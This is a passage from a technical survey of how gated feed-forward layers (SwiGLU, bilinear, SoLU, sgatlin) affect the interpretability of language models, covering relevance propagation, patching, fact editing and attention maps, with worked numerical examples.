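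Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) avoids overcounting by passing the model's output score backward, using a rule for each kind of operation that keeps the total constant. When an operation has only one input, that input receives everything. This fixes squared ReLU, whose single reading then receives 4 instead of 8. A gated neuron needs another rule, because the score has to be split between its two readings.

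*AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) divides the credit equally, so each reading in the example receives 2.64. The paper derives this split partly from the Shapley value, a game theory method for sharing a payoff among players. Players join one at a time, and each receives the average of what they add over all possible orders. If both factors start at zero, the first to join adds nothing and the second adds the entire 5.28, so each adds 2.64 on average.

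Attention already had the same problem as gates, because it also multiplies two numbers that depend on the input, the attention weight and the value. Achtibat and colleagues proved that relevance roughly doubles at each such multiplication if both factors receive full credit, so ten in a row would inflate it by a factor of about 1,000. *RelP* traces the solution, an equal split of the credit, to earlier work on LSTMs and Mamba, and *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) notes its resemblance to an older LSTM rule. The same paper points out that early versions of LRP for transformers left out the feed-forward blocks.

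Achtibat and colleagues tested their rules on two gated models, Llama 2 and Mixtral, a mixture of experts. For Llama 2, they deleted tokens from most to least relevant, then in the reverse order. If the relevance scores are accurate, the model's output score should fall quickly in the first test and slowly in the second, so a larger gap between the two curves indicates more accurate relevance scores. For Mixtral, they measured how often the token with the highest relevance score was part of the correct answer in the text.

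| Where they used the new rules | Llama 2, film reviews | Llama 2, Wikipedia | Mixtral, questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 1.72 | 7.85 | 50% |
| Attention | 2.09 | 9.49 | 70% |
| Attention and gated layers | 2.50 | 10.93 | 78% |
| Attention, gated layers and router | – | – | 96% |

The equal split in gated layers produced about half of the total improvement on Llama 2. On Mixtral it added 8 percentage points, while the rule for the router added 18. By this measure, routing was a bigger obstacle to attribution than gating, though the gains from each rule might have been different if the rules had been added in another order.

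The older rule for gated layers treated the gate as a constant and gave all the credit to the in reading, so it didn't double-count. The improvement over that rule therefore shows that sharing the credit is better than leaving the gate out, but it doesn't measure the harm of double counting.

Gradient times input overcounts, and it scored 0.12 on the film reviews and 0.18 on Wikipedia, hardly better than random scores. It also mishandles attention and normalization, so the gate is only one possible reason for its failure. A method can also get the total right without producing useful shares. Integrated gradients averages the gradient over many steps from a neutral input to the real one. In the single-neuron example, starting from zero, it gives 2.34 to the in reading and 2.94 to the gate reading, which add up to the correct 5.28. On Llama 2, however, it scored only 1.23 on the film reviews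 and 4.05 on Wikipedia.

### Approximating patching

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used LRP rules to speed up activation patching. The existing shortcut, attribution patching, multiplies the difference between a component's values on two prompts by the gradient of the model's output. It needs only two forward passes and one backward pass to estimate the effect of every component. Their method, RelP, keeps this procedure but replaces the gradient with an LRP coefficient, and uses the equal split for gates.

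The test used sentences in which two people go somewhere and one gives the other an object. The model has to name the recipient, and the second prompt swaps the two names. With 100 pairs of prompts, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues measured how closely each shortcut's estimates correlated with real patching. These are the results for the outputs of feed-forward layers:

| Model | Gated | Attribution patching | RelP |
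|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | No | 0.195 | 0.992 |
| GPT-2 medium | No | 0.551 | 0.993 |
| GPT-2 large | No | 0.006 | 0.956 |
| Pythia-70M | No | 0.507 | 0.967 |
| Pythia-410M | No | 0.501 | 0.948 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | Yes | 0.717 | 0.981 |
| Qwen2-7B | Yes | 0.471 | 0.622 |
| Gemma2-2B | Yes | 0.910 | 0.952 |

Attribution patching did better on the gated models than on the ungated ones, with an average correlation of 0.70 against 0.35, which suggests that gates are not the main reason gradients mislead. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues, following earlier work by Neel Nanda, mention other causes, including normalization and the unusual role of the first feed-forward layer in GPT-2 small.

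RelP did worst on Qwen2-7B, but it reached 0.981 on Qwen2-0.5B, a gated model from the same family, so the gate alone can't explain the low score. Qwen2-7B was also by far the largest model in the test. RelP changes the rules for normalization, activation functions and gates together, so its scores do not show how much the equal split contributed.

The equal split understates the effect of removing either reading alone. Setting either reading of the example neuron to zero removes the neuron's whole output of 5.28, but the rule gives each reading only 2.64. Scores that matched both removals would total 10.57, twice the output. For a product, no method can match the effect of removing each input and also produce shares that add up to the output. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) studies such disagreements between relevance scores and the effects of removing inputs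 one at a time. Patching is the safer choice for a researcher who wants to know what would happen if only the gate reading changed.

A more practical problem is that somebody has to write a rule for every new type of layer. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) proposes attaching the rules to the basic operations that training software already records. A gated layer would then need no rule of its own, because the software records it as matrix multiplications, an activation function and an entry-by-entry product.

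### Editing facts in a gated layer

Some methods change what a model states as fact by editing its feed-forward weights. They treat the layer as a memory, with the neurons' activations as the key and the layer's output as the value. In a gated layer, each activation is the product of two readings, but W_out still turns keys into values by ordinary matrix multiplication. Methods that edit only W_out, such as the one Meng and colleagues introduced for GPT models in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), therefore need no new mathematics for a gated layer.

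In its simplest form, an edit that makes the key k retrieve a new value v is

W_new = W_out + (v − W_out k) kᵀ / (k · k)

For example, suppose two neurons have activations of 2 and −1 on a prompt about a museum, and their out vectors contribute to the score for "Rome" with weights of 1 and 3 per unit of activation. Together they contribute 2 × 1 − 1 × 3 = −1. To raise this to 4, the formula adds 2 to the first weight and subtracts 1 from the second. The new weights are 3 and 2, so the contribution is 2 × 3 − 1 × 2 = 4.

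The gate does change the side effects. On another prompt with activations of 2 and 1, the same edit raises the score for "Rome" by 3. If the activations are −2 and 1, it lowers the score by 5. In a ReLU layer, activations are never negative, so this simple edit can never lower the score for "Rome". In a gated layer, side effects in opposite directions may partly cancel, but an edit can also make the new answer less likely on an unrelated prompt. Meng and colleagues' full method reduces side effects by accounting for how activations vary over other text.

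Researchers can also change a neuron's activation while the model runs, without changing its weights. Achtibat and colleagues used their relevance scores to find neurons in Phi-1.5, an ungated model. When they switched off a neuron associated with cold and amplified one associated with sweets, the model wrote that ice bears live in a candy store. In a gated model, amplifying a neuron could suppress the intended words instead. If the neuron's activation is −2, multiplying it by ten gives −20, so the researcher has to set both its sign and its size.

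Liu and colleagues offer some evidence that the memory view is useful in gated models, although they did not edit any models. Their method, TruthV, uses 30 labelled examples to select the neurons that best track correct answers, then combines their votes to answer new questions. On models with 2 to 13 billion parameters, it did better than other methods that require no training. The selected neurons were mostly in the middle and final layers. But a neuron can track the correct answer without causing it, so these may not be the right neurons to edit.

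### Reading attention after a short convolution

Short convolutions affect a different tool, the attention map, which displays how much weight a head gives to each earlier token. In a model with Primer's convolutions, the value at each token already contains some of its neighbours. Suppose the weights on the values are 0.6 for the current token, 0.3 for the one before it and 0.1 for the one before that. If a head gives all its attention to "Keller" in "Tom met Anna Keller", it copies

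0.6 × Keller + 0.3 × Anna + 0.1 × met

where each name stands for that token's value before the convolution. The attention map would show only "Keller".

A head that attends to several tokens can be even more misleading. If a_i is the attention on token i, the amount that the head takes from token i is

0.6 a_i + 0.3 a_(i+1) + 0.1 a_(i+2)

For a head that puts 20% of its attention on "met" and 80% on "Keller", the formula gives:

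| | Yesterday | Tom | met | Anna | Keller |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention map | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Amount used | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.48 |

"Anna" receives no attention but contributes more than "met". In a trained model, the convolution's weights differ between channels and can be negative, so a single corrected attention map may not exist. Once researchers know the attention weights, they can still calculate each token's contribution exactly, because the convolution only multiplies by fixed weights and adds. For the same reason, LRP can treat the convolution as an ordinary linear layer.

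The convolution on the keys also makes it harder to tell why a head attends to a token. In the induction example, a head attends to "Keller" because that token's key contains "Anna". The attention map correctly shows where the head attends, but the reason is not in the word "Keller" itself. A researcher could find the cause by patching the contribution of "Anna" to that key and checking whether the attention moves.

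Attention maps are incomplete explanations even in models without convolutions, because heads in earlier layers copy information between tokens. Achtibat and colleagues argue that attention alone cannot explain a model's behaviour. Convolutions add to the problem by mixing neighbouring tokens within each layer, including the first.

Hybrid models need other tools for most of their layers, because recurrent layers such as Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2 have no softmax attention map. LRP remains an option for these layers. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues took their rules for activation functions and gates partly from *MambaLRP* (2024), their earlier work on Mamba. In Gated DeltaNet's query, key and value steps, the convolution is linear and the SiLU after it has a single input, so the existing rules cover both. It is harder to follow relevance through the recurrent state, which combines information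 from all earlier tokens.

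## Models trained to test whether the activation affects interpretability

Released models differ in too many ways to isolate the activation function's effect on interpretability. Researchers can isolate it by training models that differ only in the feed-forward layer and scoring each one for interpretability. Several teams have trained models to study this effect, but they mostly tested layers they designed themselves rather than the ones in current models.

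### SoLU

Anthropic ran the best-known experiment of this kind. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, started from the approximation of GELU as x times sigmoid(1.7x) and replaced the sigmoid with a softmax over the whole layer:

SoLU(x) = x ⊙ softmax(x)

A sigmoid depends only on one neuron's reading, whereas a neuron's softmax value also falls as the readings of other neurons in the layer rise. SoLU turns the readings (4, 0, 0, 0) into about (3.8, 0, 0, 0), but shrinks (1, 1, 1, 1) to (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25). It therefore suppresses any feature spread over many neurons, which should favour networks that give each feature its own neuron.

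SoLU alone made neurons much easier to interpret, but models using it performed like ordinary ones 30–50% smaller. Adding a layer normalization after SoLU removed this performance loss. In models of 1 to 64 layers, the largest with about 50 billion parameters, SoLU with normalization performed like an ordinary model of 0.95 to 1.05 times the size. It slowed training by less than 1%.

To measure interpretability, three of the researchers judged neurons without knowing which model each came from. They looked at 60 neurons from a SoLU model and 60 from an ordinary model at each of five sizes. For each neuron, they spent a minute or two on about 20 passages that activated it strongly, and marked it interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80% of the strongest activations. In models of 1 to 40 layers, SoLU raised the share of interpretable neurons from about 35% to about 60%. In the 64-layer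 model, it raised the share only from 33% to 42%.

With 60 neurons per model, the standard error of such a difference is about 9 percentage points. The 64-layer result could easily be chance, but a rise of about 25 points at four different sizes could not. SoLU was not responsible for the whole rise, since a 16-layer model with the extra normalization but without SoLU scored about halfway between the other two.

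The normalization also undoes some of what SoLU does. If a feature produces the readings (1, 1, −1, −1), SoLU shrinks them to about (0.44, 0.44, −0.06, −0.06). Layer normalization then subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, which gives (1, 1, −1, −1) again. Elhage and colleagues studied the activations before the normalization, where such a feature appears only as small numbers, even though the out weights receive it at full strength.

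Elhage and colleagues warned that SoLU might make some features clearer by hiding others, and that researchers could then wrongly believe they had understood everything. One member of the team informally checked about a thousand examples for a single neuron that seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right". Its weak activations were much more likely to be unrelated to those words after the normalization than before it. The person checking knew whether each example came from before or after the normalization.

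The team later added a note that it had become more pessimistic about the measure. A neuron's strongest examples show only what it does when strongly active, which turned out to be a poor guide to its other activations, particularly in models designed to have clean strong activations. The note cites the team's later paper *Towards Monosemanticity*, which examines the full range of activations. None of the released models surveyed earlier uses SoLU.

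Another experiment suggests that the activation function matters. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 describe neurons and scored how well the descriptions predicted the neurons' activations. OpenAI reports that training models with different activation functions improved these scores. The functions it tried included one designed to produce sparse activations.

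### Bilinear layers

SoLU changes the activation function, while a bilinear layer removes it and keeps only the gate's multiplication of two linear projections. Shazeer had tried bilinear layers for performance, and *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability* (Sharkey, 2023) argued that they are also much easier to analyse.

The difficulty with a curve is that it mixes its inputs. Suppose two features contribute a and b to a neuron's gate reading, and the in reading is h. In a bilinear neuron, the product separates into one part for each feature:

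(a + b)h = ah + bh

With Swish on the gate, the activation is (a + b) sigmoid(a + b) h. The sigmoid depends on both features, so any division of the result into a part due to a and a part due to b is arbitrary. Sharkey argued that a bilinear layer, which has no sigmoid, can be understood as a sum of interactions between pairs of input features. Sharkey also extended the 2021 *Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, which had left out feed-forward layers, to a one-layer transformer with a bilinear feed-forward layer.

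Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, turned this into a practical method. They choose a direction t in the layer's output, for example the direction that makes the word "good" more likely. The layer's output along t is

t · FFN(x) = Σ_i (t · w_out,i)(w_gate,i · x)(w_in,i · x) = xᵀQx

where Q is a symmetric matrix that depends only on the weights. An expression of the form xᵀQx is called a quadratic form. Any such matrix has perpendicular eigenvectors v_j of length one, with eigenvalues λ_j, so

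xᵀQx = Σ_j λ_j (v_j · x)²

The layer's effect on "good" is therefore a weighted sum of squares. If most of the eigenvalues are close to zero, a researcher needs to interpret only a few directions and can find them without running the model on any text.

A case in two dimensions shows how this works. Let x₁ be the strength of negation at a token, and let x₂ be how strongly the text so far suggests a negative word such as "bad". A single neuron has gate weights (1, 0) and in weights (0, 1), and adds one unit to the score for "good" per unit of activation. Its contribution is x₁x₂, and

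Q = [0, ½; ½, 0]

This matrix has eigenvalues ½ and −½, with eigenvectors along (1, 1) and (1, −1). The decomposition is

x₁x₂ = (x₁ + x₂)²/4 − (x₁ − x₂)²/4

If x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 3, the right side is 25/4 − 1/4 = 6. If there is no negation, x₁ = 0 and the right side is 9/4 − 9/4 = 0. The two squares cancel unless both features are present, so the layer promotes "good" only when there is both a negation and an expected negative word.

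Pearce and colleagues found a circuit much like this in a six-layer model with 33 million parameters, trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. One output feature promotes words such as "good" and "safe" when a word such as "not" appears where the model otherwise tends to predict negative words. The feature's matrix has one large positive eigenvalue (0.62) and one large negative one (−0.66). The squares for these two eigenvalues alone had a correlation of 0.66 with the feature's activation, or 0.76 counting only cases where the feature was active.

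They picked this circuit because it was clear, but also examined output features more broadly in three models, the largest with 335 million parameters. When a feature was active, two eigenvectors predicted its activation with a correlation above 0.75 in most cases.

Pearce and colleagues also tested their method on a puzzle with a known answer. An image classifier had learned to answer "true" for pictures similar to a hidden image of the digit 1, or to the negative of that image. They trained a bilinear model on the same task, and its weights had one dominant eigenvector, which showed the hidden image. Earlier researchers had needed the dataset, a hint and several different methods to solve the puzzle. Pearce and colleagues could not apply their method to the original network, because it was not bilinear.

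### Is the curve what blocks exact analysis?

The algebra supports Sharkey for a single layer. A quadratic form has the same value for x and −x because the two minus signs cancel. In the two-dimensional case, a bilinear neuron outputs 6 for both (2, 3) and (−2, −3). With Swish on the gate, the outputs are 5.28 and 0.72, and with ReLU they are 6 and 0, so no matrix Q can reproduce either neuron.

One can also calculate how far Swish takes the layer from a bilinear one. For a gate reading g and an in reading h,

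Swish(g) h = gh/2 + (gh/2) tanh(g/2)

The first term is half of a bilinear neuron, and the second is what the curve adds. When g is 0.2, the second term is 10% as large as the first, so the neuron is almost bilinear. When g is 2, it is 76% as large, and for very large g the two are nearly equal. An analysis that ignored the curve would be accurate for small gate values but badly wrong for large ones.

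Removing the activation function from the gate reduces performance only slightly, at least in small models. Pearce and colleagues trained models of about 30 million parameters on TinyStories with three gates. After the same amount of data, the losses were 1.337 for the bilinear gate, 1.332 for ReGLU and 1.321 for SwiGLU. After the same training time, they were 1.337, 1.337 and 1.336, respectively. Faster code for the activation functions could restore some of SwiGLU's advantage.

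It may even be possible to remove the curve after training. Pearce and colleagues took TinyLlama, a SwiGLU model with 1.1 billion parameters, and gradually lowered Swish's β from 1 to 0 during 120 million tokens of further training. At β = 0, Swish is simply x/2, so every layer had become bilinear. After another 280 million tokens, the loss was about 0.05 higher than in a copy with β left at 1, or about 5% higher perplexity. The gap was still shrinking, and the conversion was short compared with TinyLlama's original training on 3 trillion tokens, so a longer conversion might narrow the gap further. They reported only the converted model's loss and did not analyse its weights.

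An exact formula for each layer does not by itself explain the whole model. Two bilinear layers in a row produce fourth powers of the input, and six can produce 64th powers. Attention and normalization between the layers complicate the formula further, whatever the activation function. Even within one layer of the TinyStories model, which has a 512-dimensional stream, the matrix for a single output direction contains 131,328 distinct numbers. The method is useful only if a few eigenvectors account for most of that matrix.

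The method also needs meaningful output directions to start from. In deep models these come from sparse autoencoders, so the analysis still depends on text. The autoencoder's quality matters a great deal. When Pearce and colleagues trained one for 16 times as long, the average correlation between its features and their two-eigenvector approximations rose from 0.17 to 0.59, although its reconstruction error hardly changed. An eigenvector also may not represent a single concept, because eigenvectors of the same matrix have to be perpendicular and related concepts may not be.

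Training settings also affect the results. *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024), an earlier paper on the same approach, reports that weight decay and noisy training made the features of bilinear layers look more interpretable. A bilinear model could therefore look more interpretable than a SwiGLU model only because of differences in training.

Researchers who want an approximate substitute for a layer, rather than an exact formula, can keep the activation function. *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice* (2025) imitated a feed-forward layer of Llama-3.2-3B with sparse replacements, and one with a Swish gate had almost ten times less error than ungated ones with GELU or ReLU. That comparison changed both the gate and the activation function. Adding a bilinear replacement, which has a gate but no activation function, would have shown how much of the accuracy depended on Swish.

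A gated layer's curved activation function, not its multiplication, prevents exact analysis. But Pearce and colleagues did not run the same interpretability test on SwiGLU and bilinear models, so their results show that one method works on bilinear layers, not that people understand bilinear models better overall.

### Sparsely gated linear neurons

Removing the curve costs even less if something else in the layer is nonlinear. Schug (2026), in *Sparsely gated tiny linear experts*, described a layer called sgatlin, which selects a few neurons from a very large pool and ignores the rest:

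sgatlin(x) = Σ over selected i of g_i (w_in,i · x) w_out,i

A small gating network scores every neuron, keeps the highest scores as the gating weights g_i and sets the others to zero. To save computation, it scores neurons through pairs of keys, so two lists of 100 scores are enough to rank 10,000 neurons. In one configuration, the layer has 16 groups of 10,000 neurons and selects eight from each, so 128 of 160,000 neurons (0.08%) are active for each token.

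Schug calls the neurons linear because, once the gating weights are fixed, the layer only multiplies by matrices. But the gating weights depend on the input x, and a selected neuron's score is a linear function of x. Each active neuron therefore multiplies two linear functions of x, as a bilinear neuron does. Unlike in a bilinear layer, though, most neurons are switched off completely.

Schug compared sgatlin with an ungated GELU layer, SwiGLU and two kinds of mixture of experts. The models had up to 4 billion parameters, and each comparison used the same amount of computation for every design, from 10¹⁷ to 6 × 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations. Schug reports that sgatlin improved perplexity across these budgets. The training settings came from a search on a SwiGLU model, so they probably did not favour sgatlin. However, sgatlin needs far more memory for its weights, and current chips run dense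 layers much more efficiently, so equal numbers of operations do not mean equal training times.

Schug also put an activation function back into models with 1.2 billion parameters, at the largest budget:

| Activation function on the neurons | Test perplexity |
|---|---|
| None | 18.19 |
| Swish | 20.64 |
| GELU | 20.84 |
| ReLU | 21.09 |

In ordinary gated layers, Swish, which the 2017 search selected, gives a slightly lower loss than no activation function, but in sgatlin it raised perplexity by 13%. Schug suggests that selecting the top neurons already makes the layer nonlinear enough. The usefulness of Swish therefore depends on the rest of the layer.

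The evidence on interpretability comes from a much smaller, four-layer model trained on TinyStories. Schug treated each token's gating weights as a label for the set of neurons that processed it, and looked for tokens with similar labels. Names clustered near pronouns, and forms of "to be" grouped together. For the word "dog" in one story, four of the ten most similar tokens also referred to dogs, five to other animals and one to a robot. For "wore", the most similar tokens had no obvious connection.

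Schug ran a causal test on prompts such as "The turtle was", which the model should continue with "slow". He replaced the gating weights with those from a prompt about a different noun. The effects were moderate on a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means the same effect as changing the whole prompt. They were larger at the noun than at the word before the answer, which suggests that the model retrieves such facts as soon as it processes the noun.

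These results show that the active neurons are related to meaning and influence the answer, but not that sgatlin is easier to interpret than SwiGLU, because Schug did not run the same tests on a SwiGLU model. Similar words produce similar vectors in any language model, so an ordinary layer's activations would probably form clusters too.

### Are sparser layers easier to interpret?

SoLU and sgatlin both rest on the idea that people can understand a layer more easily if fewer neurons are active at once. Swish is hard to compare with other activation functions on this measure because it almost never outputs exactly zero, so the share of readings counted as inactive depends on the chosen cutoff. If a neuron's readings follow the standard normal distribution, ReLU and squared ReLU each output zero for half of them. Swish outputs a value between −0.1 and 0.1 for 16% of the readings, and between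 −0.3 and 0.3 for 69%. A SwiGLU neuron then multiplies the Swish output by the in reading, so even a small Swish output can produce a large activation.

Squared ReLU outputs zero for the same inputs as ReLU, but it gives the strongest neurons a larger share of the total output. If four neurons have inputs of 1, 1, 1 and 3, the strongest supplies half of the total with ReLU and three-quarters with squared ReLU. Elhage and colleagues hoped that SoLU would make neurons easier to interpret partly because it is approximately sparse and grows faster than its input. Squared ReLU has both properties, although Primer's search selected it only for efficient training. This is a reason to expect more interpretable neurons in models that use it, such as Nemotron, but the SoLU experiments did not test squared ReLU.

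*Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* (Yang, Venhoff and colleagues, 2025) provides direct evidence about ReLU itself. The researchers trained eight-layer models on written records of chess games. The position on the board is known after every move, so nobody has to judge whether a neuron's pattern makes sense. For each property of the board, the researchers found the neuron that detected it best and computed that neuron's F1 score, which combines how often it is right when active with what share of true cases it detects. They then averaged the scores.

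Replacing GELU with ReLU, or keeping only the strongest activations, usually raised the average score, with larger gains in bigger models. But the sparsest models did not always score best, and Yang and colleagues had difficulty identifying the ideal level of sparsity.

Having more neurons also helped. A model whose feed-forward layers were 16 times as wide as the residual stream scored 0.53. A model with layers four times as wide scored 0.45, even with a sparse autoencoder that brought it to a similar total number of parameters. Gated models usually have fewer neurons than ungated models of the same size, so they might score lower whatever their activation function.

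Yang and colleagues used both findings to design a mixture of experts. It uses ReLU in its experts, and its router favours the experts it estimates will have the fewest active neurons. They report that it has lower perplexity than GPT-2 and is more interpretable than sparse autoencoders.

Routing can also help in models that nobody designed for interpretability. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) found that neurons in mixtures of experts were less polysemantic than neurons in ordinary feed-forward layers, and linked this to sparse routing. Each expert receives only some of the tokens, so its neurons have fewer unrelated things to respond to. Many of the newest SwiGLU models are mixtures of experts, so routing may have made their neurons easier to interpret while gating made them harder.

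Moderate sparsity therefore seems to help interpretability, at least by these measures. SoLU is a reason not to rely on sparsity too heavily, because the features that people could no longer see in SoLU's activations still reached the rest of the network.

### The missing comparison

The most direct way to find out whether SwiGLU makes models harder to interpret would be to train a SwiGLU model and a GELU model of the same size on the same text, then give both the same interpretability test. No published study appears to have done this.

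Suitable pairs of models exist. *What Language Model to Train if You Have One Million GPU Hours?* (2022) trained a GELU model and a SwiGLU model on 112 billion tokens each, narrowing the SwiGLU layers to compensate for their third matrix. The average scores on a set of language tasks were 42.79 for GELU and 42.95 for SwiGLU, so a difference in interpretability would be hard to attribute to capability. The paper compared the models' performance but not their interpretability.

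A single pair of models would also leave the cause unclear, since SwiGLU both adds a gate and changes the curve. Adding an ungated Swish model and a GeGLU model would separate the two effects. The experiments described so far suggest that the gate would make a clear difference and that the choice between Swish and GELU would hardly matter, but this is a prediction. Pearce and colleagues' two versions of TinyLlama are promising for testing the narrower question of whether the curve matters inside a gate, because they share nearly all their training.

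The test would need more care than the one for SoLU. Raters would have to see examples of all four of a SwiGLU neuron's sign combinations, including weak ones. They would also have to judge more neurons, roughly 1,500 per model, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 5 percentage points. At a minute and a half per neuron, that would take about 75 hours for two models, and more if raters looked at each sign combination separately.
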